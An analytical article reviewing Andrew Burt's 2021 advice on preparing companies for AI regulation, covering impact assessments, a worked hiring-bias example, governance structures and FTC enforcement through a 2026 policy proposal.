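# Andrew Burt on preparing companies for AI regulation: the 2021 advice and how it has held up

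## Who Andrew Burt is and what the 2021 article argued

Andrew Burt is a US lawyer and entrepreneur who works on the legal risks of artificial intelligence (AI). In April 2021 he published "New AI Regulations Are Coming. Is Your Organization Ready?" in *Harvard Business Review*, urging companies to prepare for new rules before governments had finished writing them. The United States then had no national law on AI, and the European Union had only just proposed one. By December 2026, US and European regulators and legislatures had done enough for his advice to be compared with what happened.

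The advice concerns deployers, meaning organisations that use an AI system in their business, whether or not they built it. A bank that buys a credit-scoring model and uses it on loan applicants is a deployer. So is a hospital that trains its own diagnostic tool and uses it on the wards.

### Burt's career and commercial interest

Burt graduated from Yale Law School in 2014 and joined the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), where he advised the head of the Cyber Division on policy. A firm biography on the website Practice Source lists him as lead author of the FBI's after-action report on the 2014 data breach at Sony. An after-action report examines what went wrong in an incident, and Burt later advised companies to do much of that work on their AI systems before an incident happened.

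After the FBI, Burt spent six years as chief legal officer at Immuta, a data-governance company. *Andrew Burt*, a profile from ZwillGen, the law firm he now advises, describes the team he built at Immuta as lawyers who automated compliance requirements for data scientists.

While still at Immuta, Burt founded the law firm bnh.ai, short for "Burt and Hall", with the data scientist Patrick Hall. It opened to the public in March 2020. Hall is not a lawyer, and they chose Washington because its rules let lawyers and non-lawyers run a law firm together, as Burt explained in VentureBeat's *bnh.ai is a new law firm focusing only on AI*. Burt sorted AI liabilities into fairness, privacy and security. Clients mostly came before any lawsuit, to learn what could go wrong or already was. By May 2021 they included some of the largest US technology companies, along with firms in finance, insurance and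 healthcare, according to Kahn's (2021) *Law firms are building A.I. expertise as regulation looms*. Hall told Kahn that the firm sometimes wrote code to correct a client's model.

Burt also contributed to the AI Risk Management Framework, the voluntary guidance on AI risks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published in January 2023, though the extent of his role is unclear. The hosts of a 2026 podcast, transcribed in Red Clover Advisors' *AI Governance at Scale*, introduced him as a co-author. Burt described a smaller role in the same conversation, saying that a team wrote the framework and that his law firm joined as researchers with practical experience. On the day of publication, he predicted in BigDATAwire's *NIST Puts AI Risk Management on the Map with New Framework* (2023) that the guidance would set the standard of care, the level of caution that a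 court expects of a reasonable company.

The law firm later took the name Luminos.Law. ZwillGen, a larger technology law firm, bought it in a deal that closed on 31 December 2024 (Andrews, *ZwillGen acquires AI law firm Luminos.Law*), and it now operates as ZwillGen's AI Division. By then Burt had moved on to software with a second company, Luminos.AI, which sells tools that assess and test AI systems for legal risk. Burt told the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, that law firms cannot take outside investment, so the software needed a separate company. Luminos.AI raised $1.7 million in its first funding round.

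Burt has sold the services that his article recommends. When he told companies to review their AI more often, he was running a firm that reviewed AI for a fee. In March 2026 he announced another product in *Introducing the ZwillGen Automated AI Governance Package* (Burt, 2026), which describes it as a full governance framework that ZwillGen designs and Luminos.AI automates. ZwillGen advertises that the package includes automated risk and impact assessments. Burt is open about this commercial interest. In the 2026 podcast he recommended that companies talk to people like him and said this was a self-interested plug.

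None of that makes the advice wrong. But bnh.ai stood to gain business from the regulation Burt predicted, so it seems reasonable to give his confidence less weight than a disinterested observer's.

### The spring of 2021

The article followed several weeks of regulatory activity on AI. In March 2021 five US financial regulators sent 17 questions about AI to the institutions they supervise, according to Orrick's *AI Tips* (2021). On 19 April the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection and competition agency, published a blog post on truth, fairness and equity in companies' use of AI, which Arnold & Porter's *AI Under Regulatory Scrutiny* (2021) cited as a reason for US businesses to review their compliance programmes. Two days later the European Commission proposed the AI Act, with fines of up to 6 percent of a company's global sales, though CSET, a technology-policy centre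 at Georgetown University, noted that approval could take several years. Some US states were also acting without Congress, and the security company Kudelski Security gave Virginia's Consumer Data Protection Act as an example.

### What Burt argued

The following account of the article is second-hand. It relies on Monitaur's *New AI Regulations Are Coming. Is Your Organization Ready?* (2021), a short summary that reuses the article's title, and on interviews Burt and Hall gave before and after the article appeared.

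According to Monitaur, Burt started from the claim that AI systems fail often. Hall supported this with a count of 1,200 publicly reported failures from the previous three years, which he and other researchers had helped to document with CSET and the non-profit Partnership on AI. Kahn mentions a pedestrian killed by an Uber self-driving car in Arizona, and false arrests after facial-recognition software misidentified people. The count is good evidence that failures are common in absolute terms. It is weaker evidence of how often any given system fails, because it doesn't include the number of systems in use and leaves out failures that companies didn't disclose.

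If failures are frequent, a single check before launch will miss many of them. Burt concluded that deployers need to review their systems more often, and more rigorously where the risk is higher. He gave a technical reason that August in an interview with Vanian (2021), *Why this law firm only works on artificial intelligence*. A machine-learning system can change as it takes in new data and as its users behave differently. A model that treats applicants fairly at launch may not do so months later, so a company has to keep monitoring it in a way that ordinary software seldom requires.

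Hall also complained to Kahn that companies often reward machine-learning teams for good average performance or a high benchmark score, even when the system can fail catastrophically on an unusual case. He wanted teams to think more like aerospace engineers, who assume that any system can fail and look for the point where it does. This affects who should review a model as well as how often, because a team that has just hit its performance target has little reason to look for the case that breaks the model.

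This explains the interest in independent review, a check of an AI system by people who did not build it and do not gain from its release. In the 2026 podcast, Burt listed reliance on outside expertise as one of the things regulators keep asking for. An outside firm such as bnh.ai can meet that definition, although a reviewer that hopes the client will hire it again also has an interest in the outcome.

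The most practical part of the article dealt with the number of different rules. In 2021, companies faced draft laws, agency guidance and voluntary frameworks from several governments, each with its own vocabulary. Burt's answer, in Monitaur's summary, was that any impact assessment comes down to documenting the risks each AI system creates and describing how the company has addressed each one. For a hiring tool, the company might record the risk that the model scores older applicants lower, the test it ran for this, and the change it made as a result.

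In 2026, Burt offered an explanation for why governments that draft their laws separately end up asking for the same thing. He said regulators have few staff, a limited understanding of fast-moving technologies, and a limited number of things they can tell a company to do. So they tend to settle on telling companies to write down the risks, deal with them and bring in third parties. He pointed to older regimes that work this way, including the oversight of car safety and US health-privacy law, which lets an expert determine that patient data no longer identify anyone. The argument is plausible and does not depend on anything peculiar to AI. But it concerns the form of regulation, and two regulators that both demand a written assessment can still disagree about what belongs in it.

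The response on record is favourable, but it comes from a fellow vendor, Monitaur, which sells assurance for machine-learning systems. Monitaur thought that Burt had raised important issues and that most organisations, accustomed to one-off audits, would have to change their practices quite extensively. It also said his thinking was similar to its own.

### How much of this was common opinion

Much of the advice was already in circulation. Two days before the date on Burt's article, the law firm Sheppard Mullin had discussed the FTC post, the financial regulators' request and the EU proposal together in National Law Review's *Wondering How To Use AI?* (2021). Debevoise's *The Future of AI Regulation (Part 4)* (2021) followed a week later and listed 24 steps that companies could take immediately, on subjects including board reporting, documentation, staff training and vendor management. Orrick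 published ten steps of its own in July.

The closest match is *AI Regulation Part 2*, a guide that Peter Schildkraut of Arnold & Porter published in May 2021. Schildkraut warned that waiting for the new rules might make compliance harder and, unlike most people who gave such warnings, explained how. Some models incorporate their training data, and various privacy laws let people withdraw their consent to the storage of their data. A company that has not planned for this may have to scrap a model and start again to remove one person's data. Planning for removal at the design stage can make it as easy as possible.

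Schildkraut also shared Burt's view that effort should follow risk. He advised companies to ask first what the worst harm could be. If it is trivial, an extensive assessment wastes resources from a compliance point of view; if the system could damage someone's health, safety or welfare, careful assessment is a prudent investment. And he wanted records, partly because regulators would ask for them and partly for defence in court. An AI system works from probabilities and will sometimes be wrong even when its makers have done everything properly, so a company needs evidence that it took care. (He added a caution that Monitaur's summary of Burt lacks: keeping more documents brings problems of its own, and a retention policy has to balance the two.)

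So Burt was not alone in his advice, but his version seems distinctive for its brevity. Debevoise offered 24 steps, while Burt offered a two-part core and a rule about frequency, which is easier to remember and start on. However, a company could follow the short version and still overlook, say, its contracts with vendors.

The agreement among these authors is weaker evidence than it looks, because they all worked for firms that sold legal advice on AI. Regulators provided better support. The FTC, which had nothing to sell, published a post that recommended testing algorithms before and during use and mentioned independent audits.

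### Three claims that events can test

Burt's case for early preparation depends on three claims about the world after April 2021.

One claim in the article is that new AI laws would come. It was safe to predict that some law would, because the European Commission had already published a draft. It was harder for a company deciding what to spend in 2021 to predict when the laws would start to apply, and whether they would cover companies that only use AI or just the firms that build it. Money spent preparing for a rule that arrives five years late, or never, is partly wasted unless the work has other benefits. Burt thought it would have them. He told Vanian that it was bad practice to wait for something bad to happen before thinking about risk, which is a reason to prepare even if no legislature acts.

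Another claim is that the FTC would act under existing laws, without waiting for Congress. The clearest statement of this from Burt's firm in those weeks came from Hall, who told Kahn he was astonished by how much of AI was already regulated while companies carried on in ignorance. He thought enforcement agencies had mostly been too busy with other things to pursue the subtler cases of algorithmic discrimination, but that this was about to change, and he welcomed the FTC's signals of a crackdown. Burt had made the same point about existing law when the firm launched in 2020. He objected to the idea that AI regulation was starting from zero and cited SR 11-7, the Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on risks from mathematical models. FTC cases about AI brought under older statutes can settle whether the claim was right.

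The last claim, that the various requirements were alike enough for a company to prepare early, matters most in practice. If the laws differed in substance, an assessment written in 2021 would need rewriting for each of them. There was some reason to doubt the claim at the time. Schildkraut listed eight qualities that NIST suggested reviewing in an AI system and eight principles from the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, and only accountability appears by name on both lists. Oduro, Moss and Metcalf (2022), in *Obligations to assess*, wrote that US and EU proposals were both moving towards compulsory assessments, but noted that these would cover effects on individuals, communities and society, well beyond the technical tests that the industry knew. A company that had prepared by measuring its model's accuracy would have done only part of what such a law required.

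But some support comes from an opponent of these laws. The Hyperdimensional newsletter's *Impact Assessments are the Wrong Way to Regulate Frontier AI* argues that a group of impact-assessment laws is among the worst options available and likely to deter companies from adopting AI, yet it also describes the laws as "more alike than not". Its author has no services to sell based on that similarity, and contradictory laws would have been easier for him to criticize.

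## How to carry out the steps Burt recommends

A company can follow Burt's advice in six steps. It first lists its uses of AI, then ranks them by risk, assesses each risk in writing, fixes the risk or records its decision to accept it, asks someone independent to check the work, and repeats the review after release. The written assessment and the repeated review come from the 2021 article, as Monitaur summarised it. Much of the rest comes from what Burt has said since, especially in his 2026 podcast interview.

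The steps fit NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which has four functions. Map means working out what a system is for, whom it affects and what could go wrong. Measure means testing for those problems and tracking them over time. Manage means deciding what to do about the results. Govern covers responsibilities and rules, and applies across the other three.

| Step | NIST function | Choice to make | Usual failure | Sign of it |
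|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the uses | Govern, Map | What counts as a separate use | Listing only the products the company has bought | One entry for a chatbot that five departments use differently |
| Rank them by risk | Map | Which uses get a full review | Giving every use the same form | The files on a note-taking tool and a hiring tool are equally long |
| Assess and document | Map, Measure | Which harms to test for, and on what data | Testing only accuracy or resistance to attack | No results for ordinary users or for separate groups |
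| Fix or accept | Manage | Change the system, limit it, accept the risk or drop the use | Nobody decides | Risks stay open after launch with no name beside them |
| Independent check | Measure | Who reviews, and to whom they report | The reviewer depends on the team under review | Reviews never delay or change a release |
| Repeat | Measure, Manage | How often, and what triggers an early review | Treating approval as permanent | The last test is older than the current version of the model |

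### Listing and ranking the uses

Companies tend to review the model when they should review how they use it. On the Red Clover Advisors podcast, Burt described companies that want to adopt Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and review only the contract and the vendor's model card (a document on the model's tests and limits). He thinks most of the risk comes from how a company uses the model. A developer who gets coding help from a model in a sandbox, a closed test environment, can catch its mistakes. If the same model writes emails and sends them outside the company, a mistake may go unnoticed until a customer complains. Burt admits that reviewing each use adds a lot of complexity.

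His examples suggest two questions for the ranking: whether a person checks the output before it takes effect, and whether the system deals with customers or only with staff. A human check reduces risk only if the person has the time and authority to reject what the system produces. A hiring tool may look internal because only recruiters see it, but it can harm people outside the company. Asking Schildkraut's question about the worst possible harm would reveal that risk.

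### A hiring tool, worked through

Suppose a company uses a model to score job applications and passes the highest-scoring ones to its recruiters. The company rates this use as high-risk and checks the results for 100 applicants from each of two ethnic groups. The model advances 60 people from group A and 42 from group B, so group B's selection rate is 70% of group A's.

Under the "four-fifths rule" in US federal hiring guidelines, enforcement agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.80 in such comparisons as evidence of adverse impact, according to the Code of Federal Regulations (2010). Adverse impact, also called disparate impact, is a markedly worse outcome for a protected group under a rule that appears neutral.

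The company looks for a cause and finds that the model favours applicants with a short commute. Commuting distance turns out not to predict job performance, so the company removes it and records the test, the change and the reason. In the next batch of the same size, 60 people from group A advance and 51 from group B, a ratio of 0.85. Three months later, after the vendor has updated the model, the company tests again and the figures are 60 and 45, a ratio of 0.75, which it would have missed if it had stopped testing at 0.85.

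However, numbers this small vary by chance. Even if group B's true selection rate had stayed the same, a change of six or more in either direction would happen about four times in ten. So the 0.75 is a reason to find out what the update did and to look at more applicants, not proof that the fix has failed.

Adding the last two batches together gives 120 out of 200 for group A and 96 out of 200 for group B. The ratio of the two rates is exactly 0.80, which is not below the guideline, so the company passes the four-fifths test. But if the tool favoured neither group, a gap that large would appear fewer than two times in a hundred, so the difference is hard to attribute to chance.

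This is why lawyers call the guideline a rule of thumb. HR-Guide's *EEO*, a reference page on employment law, describes it as a matter of administrative convenience that courts have criticised. Under the guideline, smaller differences can still count when they are significant in statistical and practical terms, so it is not a safe harbour, a threshold that protects anyone who meets it. A ratio below 0.80 does not make a tool illegal either, because the employer can still defend the tool as related to the job and necessary to the business.

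The rule lacks a clear empirical basis, but Oduro and colleagues found that it is still the main way technology companies and open-source fairness tools measure discrimination. They attribute some of its appeal to how easily it fits machine-learning methods. When Burt described his company's bias calculator to the IAPP, he called testing against legal thresholds "the floor" and said companies could add methods from current research. In the hiring example, the company might check whether the model rejects well-qualified applicants from group B more often than equally qualified ones from group A. It might also check smaller groups, such as older women in group B, because an overall ratio can hide their results.

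### Where the guideline stands in 2026

The four-fifths rule comes from the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four federal agencies, including the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), adopted in 1978. The EEOC enforces Title VII, the employment part of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. In May 2023 it published *Title VII and AI*, which discussed how the existing requirements might apply to AI hiring tools.

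The federal government has since turned against the guidelines. In a Justice Department opinion of 9 June, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), the Office of Legal Counsel acknowledges that they are still in effect but concludes that they are unconstitutional. Its main objection is that they hold employers liable for unequal results regardless of likely intent, and so push employers towards decisions based on race. The EEOC then planned to rescind the interpretive part of the guidelines in November, effective January 2027, according to National Law Review's *The EEOC's Regulatory Agenda* (2026). By October the proposal had gone to the White House for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. The EEOC does not appear to have finalised the rescission by early December.

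Employers would still face lawsuits without the guidelines. Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991, and an agency can't repeal a statute. Applicants and state agencies can still bring claims, and a Justice Department opinion does not bind the courts that hear them. National Law Review explains that employers would lose the accepted method for proving that a test relates to the job, but would still have to prove it.

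How much employers must show to justify a screening practice is now disputed. The central question in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, by former EEOC chair Burrows (2026), is whether a screening device measures what the job requires. The Office of Legal Counsel would ask much less of employers, who would only have to show that a practice rationally serves a valid business purpose.

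The opinion also affects how a company should fix a problem, because it treats even a race-neutral change as intentional discrimination if the purpose was to alter the racial balance. In the example, the company's reason for removing the commuting score therefore matters. A record showing that commuting distance doesn't predict performance is much safer than a note that group B needed nine more passes.

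The opinion draws on *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 Supreme Court case that New Haven lost after it threw out the results of a firefighters' promotion exam on which white candidates had done better. But the Court said that employers may consider fairness to all groups while they design a test. This suggests correcting the tool for future applicants and being very cautious about throwing out results people have already earned.

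None of this is a good reason to stop testing. Even the Office of Legal Counsel accepts statistics as one kind of evidence of intentional discrimination, so an employer has reason to know its own numbers under either reading of the law. The experts in *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (Maurer, 2026) also warn employers against abandoning the analysis.

The National Law Review recommends keeping the records and doing the analysis under attorney-client privilege, which can protect candid legal advice from disclosure to an opponent. But a company that wants to show a regulator its work will need an account it is willing to disclose.

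### Who should run the review

Burt's strongest opinions in the podcast were about committees. He said many companies set up an AI governance committee with someone from every department, and then nothing gets done. One prospective customer told him that 15 people had to approve the purchase of his software. The time for review has also shrunk. Clients who once had six months' notice of their first generative AI system now say they get three weeks, or discover that agents are already running.

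During the conversation he coined the term "governance debt" for what builds up when oversight is too slow or lacks authority. The term is modeled on technical debt, the repair work that programmers put off to release software sooner.

Burt also thinks committees lack seniority. Their members often rank one level below the top executives, and they tend to lose when they raise a risk with the head of product, whose job is to release things quickly. He would have companies appoint one or two leads at executive level, give them a budget and the authority to decide, and put any committee under them. He prefers lawyers for the role and admits he is biased. He cites the chief privacy officer as a precedent, a senior post that combined legal and technical knowledge when companies began to collect data on a large scale.

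The podcast's co-host Jodi Daniels, a privacy consultant, said she mostly sees senior people on these committees, but far too many of them. So the advice about size has more support than the claim about rank. A powerful lead also brings a risk, since one person can approve a bad system faster than 15 can. This makes the independent check more important, and someone other than the lead should do it.

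Giving someone authority won't help much if the lawyers don't know what the engineers have built. Burt (2025), in *A Data Scientist and a Lawyer Walk Into… Two Different Bars*, describes a typical review. A data scientist asks whether a model can go live, and the lawyer asks for a written description. Collecting the information from colleagues and several software tools takes a week. In the third week they discover that nobody has tested the model for bias, and the lawyer has to ask other lawyers which tests to use. Burt says the process usually takes three to six months. Companies under pressure then either skip the review or let it hold everything up.

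In the podcast, Burt suggested a simple remedy, which is for lawyers to meet with the engineers and find out how they already manage and document risks. This should happen early because, as Oduro and colleagues note, technical systems often don't routinely produce the data that an assessment needs. The hiring company could not have calculated any of its ratios without a record of who applied and who advanced.

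Lawyers should also be wary when engineers reply that they do red teaming, meaning deliberate attempts to make a system fail, and that they have safeguards in place. Burt thinks both are useful but insufficient. Red teams concentrate on malicious users and pay much less attention to ordinary users, who account for most of the traffic. Safeguards must not slow the system down, so their rules are very basic. He guessed that the two together cover 80 or 90 percent of what is needed, but gave no source for the figure. They can miss problems like the hiring tool's, which advanced 42 people from one group and 60 from the other even though nobody attacked it and it never produced an offensive sentence.

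### Why agents make the problem worse

An agent is an AI system that can take actions, such as sending messages or changing records, with little supervision. Burt's first worry is that agents can do many of the things a person can, which means many more things can go wrong. His second, which he calls a math problem, is that a few lawyers have to cover dozens, hundreds or thousands of systems, and agents are cheap to create.

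Reviews can quickly fall behind as the number of systems grows. If two lawyers can each handle five reviews at a time and each review takes three months, they finish 40 a year. That is enough to review 30 systems annually, but 400 agents would take them ten years, and most of the agents would have changed or disappeared by then.

Burt's solution is automation, which he also sells. One prototype he described to the IAPP writes down the legal standards a system must meet and uses them to train an AI "judge" that evaluates the system's output. Some automation seems unavoidable at this scale, but the judge is another AI system that needs review, and it can miss a harm that nobody thought to include in its standards. Ranking systems by risk also helps and requires no new product. A company can restrict what most of its agents can do and have its lawyers focus on the few that could seriously hurt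 someone.

### Two objections

The procedure relies on companies to examine themselves honestly. In *An Institutional View of Algorithmic Impact Assessments*, Selbst, a law professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, doubts that they will. He points out that only the firm has the information and expertise to assess its system. Any assessment rule therefore leaves the firm a good deal of discretion, and a firm that wants to make money and avoid liability has reason not to look closely for problems. In the hiring example, the company chose which groups to compare and which applicants to count, and an outsider would struggle to tell whether it had picked the most flattering comparison.

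Selbst is also sceptical of independent review, because professional assessors want repeat business and benefit from a reputation for being friendly to the industry. A company can reduce the problem by having its board or audit committee choose the reviewer and letting the reviewer decide what to test.

Selbst also offers the best reply to his own objection. He says assessments should make developers think about harm early and leave a record that policymakers can learn from. He expects the first to be difficult in the short term. The second can succeed even when firms comply only in part, and assessments may become normal within the industry over time. But I find no reason in his argument to expect quick results, and it does little for an applicant whom the tool rejects in the meantime.

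Kaminski, a law professor at the University of Colorado, makes a more basic criticism in *Regulating the Risks of AI*. She argues that risk regulation usually assumes a technology will be used and then tries to fix it, when sometimes it would be better not to use it. Raising the hiring ratio from 0.70 to 0.85, for instance, doesn't settle whether a model should be sifting applicants at all. She also argues that risk regulation copes badly with harms that are hard to count and rarely compensates the people who suffer them. She criticises the light-touch versions common in AI governance for lacking the feedback that lawsuits provide, and she classes NIST's approach as enterprise risk management, in which an organisation manages risk through its own internal processes.

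The NIST framework does allow for that question. A company uses the Map stage to inform an initial decision on whether to go ahead, and at the Manage stage it decides again whether to proceed with deployment. Burt's focus on uses helps because a company can drop one use without giving up the model. But the framework is voluntary, and a company that has already paid for a tool will be inclined to keep it. Before buying anything, a company would do better to write down why it needs AI for the task and what the alternative is.

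Her point about lawsuits is a weaker objection to a company's own review, because the review supplements existing liability rather than replacing it. A rejected applicant can still sue under Title VII.

### How many companies do this

Burt's evidence on corporate readiness is anecdotal. He gave no percentages, and he mostly meets companies that are thinking of hiring him, which are a poor sample. He said in the podcast that companies with consumer-facing products, and those in sensitive areas such as employment and healthcare, take AI risk most seriously. He expects many others to wait for large failures or serious fines, though he said plenty of companies are already acting.

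Requiring algorithmic impact assessments doesn't guarantee that they get done, either. Canada requires them within its federal government, but Selbst cites press reports that raised doubts about how often departments complete them.

Neither Burt nor his critics offer data on whether companies that follow such a procedure cause less harm or face fewer lawsuits than companies that don't. Finding a fault earlier plausibly reduces the harm it does, if someone then acts on it. A company can collect some evidence of its own by recording how often its reviews find a problem and how often it changes the system as a result.

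## What the FTC signalled and what it did

Burt's firm expected the FTC to act on AI under existing laws. The clearest sign in spring 2021 that it would was the staff post of 19 April, and the agency's later cases show how far it followed through.

### The April 2021 post

The FTC's staff named three existing laws that matter to companies using AI. The Fair Credit Reporting Act can apply when an algorithm is used to deny people jobs, housing, credit or insurance. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bans discrimination in lending. Section 5 of the FTC Act, the broadest of the three, bans unfair or deceptive business practices. The staff wrote that such practices would include selling or using racially biased algorithms.

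Most of the post was practical advice. It said companies should check whether their data leave out some populations and, if so, limit where they use the model. They should test for discrimination before using an algorithm and periodically afterwards, and consider publishing independent audits. To show why independence matters, the staff cited outside researchers who had found racial bias in a healthcare algorithm by examining data that a hospital gave them. The post also said companies should tell the truth about how they use people's data and avoid claims they can't support, such as a promise of "100% unbiased hiring decisions".

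The next day the privacy group EPIC reported, in *FTC* (2021), that the agency had announced that racially biased algorithms violate the FTC Act. The FTC's post was staff guidance, though EPIC's description makes it sound like a ruling. Staff guidance binds neither companies nor courts, and the FTC would still have to prove each case under the statute.

The staff also simplified the law on unfairness, writing that a practice is unfair if it causes "more harm than good". They gave the full test further down. Under it, a practice is unfair if it causes, or is likely to cause, substantial injury to consumers that they cannot reasonably avoid and that benefits to consumers or to competition do not outweigh.

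Asking only whether a practice does more harm than good leaves out how serious the injury is and whether people can avoid it. A shopping app whose poor recommendations waste a little of everyone's time may do more harm than good, but it probably isn't unfair in the legal sense, because the injury is small and customers can ignore the advice. A shopper whom a store's cameras wrongly identify as a thief is much worse off, and can't avoid a system they don't know about. Companies should therefore look hardest at systems that affect people who never chose to use them.

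### Everalbum and model deletion

The staff cited a case the FTC was about to finish against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app called Ever. *FTC Orders Destruction of Algorithms Created From Unlawfully Acquired Data* (Singer and Goodyear, 2021) reports that in 2017 the company added a feature that sorted photos by face, turned it on by default, and didn't let most users turn it off until 2019. Everalbum also used customers' photos to develop face-recognition services that it sold to businesses. The FTC alleged that the company had misled users by saying that it would not apply face recognition unless they opted in and that it would delete their photos when they deactivated their accounts.

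The FTC issued the final order on 6 May 2021, 17 days after the staff post. Everalbum had to delete the photos of users who had asked to deactivate their accounts. It also had to destroy any models it had developed "in whole or in part" with its users' biometric information. This remedy is called model deletion, or algorithmic disgorgement.

The reasoning is that a model retains what it learned from the photos, so a company that deletes only the photos keeps most of what it gained. The FTC had let companies keep such gains before, including in a 2019 settlement with Google and YouTube over children's data. Rebecca Slaughter, then acting chair, compared the new remedy to making a company hand back money from a deceptive sale.

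The order probably mattered more as a precedent than as a punishment. Everalbum had closed the Ever app in August 2020, and its business arm said its current model used no data from it. The FTC also couldn't seek a fine for a first offence. But a company whose main product is a model could lose far more from deletion than from a fine, and the words "in part" mean that one unlawful source of data may be enough to require deletion. Schildkraut had warned that companies might have to scrap a model when people withdrew their consent, and the Everalbum order showed that a regulator could also make them scrap one.

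### The cases that followed

The FTC later published a summary of its AI work up to January 2025, which covers Lina Khan's time as chair. The summary lists 15 cases, sorted by main allegation.

| Main allegation | Cases | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Deceptive claims or practices involving AI products | 9 | Automators AI, Rytr, DoNotPay, Ascend Ecom, Empire Holdings, FBA Machine, IntelliVision, Evolv, NGL Labs |
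| Misuse of data | 5 | Everalbum, Kurbo/Weight Watchers, Edmodo, Ring, Avast |
| Biased outcomes | 1 | Rite Aid |

Sorting the cases takes some judgement. Everalbum, for example, also deceived its users, but its misuse of data led to the unusual remedy. The count leaves out nine companies, including Drizly and BetterHelp, that the FTC lists beside its work on AI claims, because their cases were mainly about privacy and data security. It also leaves out Snap. The FTC referred a complaint about Snap's chatbot to the Justice Department.

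Six of the nine deception cases belong to Operation AI Comply, a sweep that the FTC launched in September 2024 against AI-powered scams and deceptive AI claims. One was against DoNotPay, which had advertised a chatbot as a substitute for a human lawyer. In a case outside the sweep, NGL Labs, which ran an anonymous messaging app, allegedly made false claims that its AI filtered out cyberbullying. The FTC banned the company from offering anonymous messaging apps to anyone under 18.

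The Rite Aid case is the only one mainly about biased outcomes. In December 2023 the FTC banned the pharmacy chain from using face recognition, after alleging that its system had led to false accusations of shoplifting, mostly against people of colour and some against children. Because Rite Aid deployed the system, the case is close to the situation Burt had in mind.

Burt's firm was therefore right that the FTC would act without a new law. But Hall had expected agencies to pursue subtler cases of algorithmic discrimination, and the FTC mostly didn't. One case in 15 is a small share for a problem the staff had stressed, especially on a list the FTC compiled to show how active it had been. This is probably partly because deception is easier to prove. The agency can compare what a company promised with what it delivered, whereas in an unfairness case it must show a substantial injury and weigh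 that against the benefits.

The 15 cases average about four a year across the economy, so an ordinary company's chance of facing one was small. A company that prepared only by testing for bias would have prepared for the rarest kind of case, though it would have had other reasons to run those tests, such as the risk of lawsuits under Title VII.

### The change after January 2025

Under President Trump, the FTC's new chair, Andrew Ferguson, removed much of the agency's earlier guidance, though this did not change Section 5. Common Dreams' *Trump FTC Deletes Lina Khan-Era Blog Posts* quotes Wired reports that the agency took down four years' worth of business posts in March 2025 and more posts about AI later that year. The April 2021 post may have been among them, since four years back from March 2025 reaches the spring of 2021, but the reports do not name it and no public account appears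 to confirm its removal.

The FTC narrowed its enforcement but did not stop it. It took action against Air AI over claims about its customer-service product, and in September 2025 it ordered seven chatbot companies to report on their safety practices, according to PPC Land's *FTC move could force Colorado to rewrite new AI bias law* (2026). That December it reopened and set aside its order against Rytr, a generative AI company from the 2024 sweep. In July 2026 it announced a settlement with RentGrow under one of the three laws that FTC staff had named in 2021. RentGrow's tenant-screening tool had produced inaccurate reports.

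### The 2026 proposal

On 1 July 2026 the FTC published a proposed policy statement on what it calls the suppression of accuracy in AI systems. In December 2025 President Trump had ordered the agency to explain when its ban on deception overrides state laws that require changes to "truthful outputs". The FTC, under Ferguson, approved the draft by two votes to none.

The theory starts from the ordinary test for deception, which is whether a company has said, omitted or done something likely to mislead a reasonable consumer about something material. The FTC argues that AI companies tell customers, openly or by implication, that their systems are built to give the best answer the technology allows. If a company secretly trains a system to put some other goal first, its customers don't get what they were led to expect. The FTC's example is a developer that trains a model to correct "historical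 injustices" in the facts without telling users. Hallucinations, the false statements that models produce because of technical limits, don't count as deception under this theory.

A company can avoid the problem by disclosing the other goal, but the disclosure has to be prominent and persistent enough to change what customers expect, which a line in the terms of service probably won't do.

Complying with state law is no excuse under this theory. The FTC (2026) says Colorado's AI law, for example, appears to coerce companies into altering their models' outputs. A company that did this without telling its customers might be deceiving them. The FTC argues that federal law preempts, or displaces, state law to the extent that they conflict.

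The FTC has a reasonable case for part of this. People ask AI systems about their health and money, and the agency cites a figure that more than 90 percent of users do no further fact-checking. If a company advertised an impartial medical chatbot while secretly training it to favour a sponsor's drug, few people would object to calling that deception. Moriarty (2026), a former adviser to Khan and no ally of the current leadership, points out in *The FTC Statement on AI Bias Lacks Conviction* that the legal analysis concerns what companies claim about their models. They remain free to build a "woke" chatbot if they don't claim otherwise.

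It is harder to say how much a company promises by implication. Moriarty notes that the FTC once refused to treat pure omissions as deceptive, because the concept of deception would then have almost no limit. The new theory comes close to treating them that way, because under it the general purpose of an AI system implies a promise.

### The objections

Groups that usually disagree about regulation opposed the draft. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, filed a joint comment with two other non-profits (Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future and EFF, 2026). They argue that no language model has a neutral state for a developer to return to. A model learns the statistical patterns of its training text, and developers then have to choose which answers it should prefer before it is much use. If the FTC decides which of those choices distort the truth, they say, it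 is judging speech, much as if it told newspapers to carry a disclaimer about their politics. They also point out that the FTC singles out "so-called 'equity'" as a suspect goal, and that a later Commission could use the same power over what models say about vaccines or the climate.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, shares the FTC's dislike of varied state AI laws, which gives its criticism of the agency some weight. Purnell and Thierer (2026), in *R Street Comment on FTC “Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy”*, say the agency confuses a government imposing an ideology on AI systems with a developer choosing one. They argue that video games can express political values without a label, and that critics and researchers can tell the public about a product's leanings.

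The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) also regards a developer's choices about what a chatbot says as protected speech. But it treats discrimination in decisions about jobs, housing and credit as conduct, so a law against it doesn't force anyone to say something false. The ACLU adds that the FTC offers no evidence that consumers expect AI tools to ignore anti-discrimination law. This seems right for a hiring tool, whose buyers presumably want to stay within the law, although they may still want to know how the vendor made the tool comply.

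Burt's own firm is among the critics. In *Truth Isn’t a Factory Setting* (2026), ZwillGen argues that reducing bias makes models more accurate. Early face-recognition systems learned mostly from white male faces and did worse on everyone else, until developers improved the training data. That is a good answer to the FTC's suggestion that fairness comes at the expense of truth, but it doesn't cover every case. A company can also narrow a gap between groups by dropping information that does help to predict the outcome, and then the model may get less accurate. (ZwillGen sells bias testing, so it has an interest here as well.)

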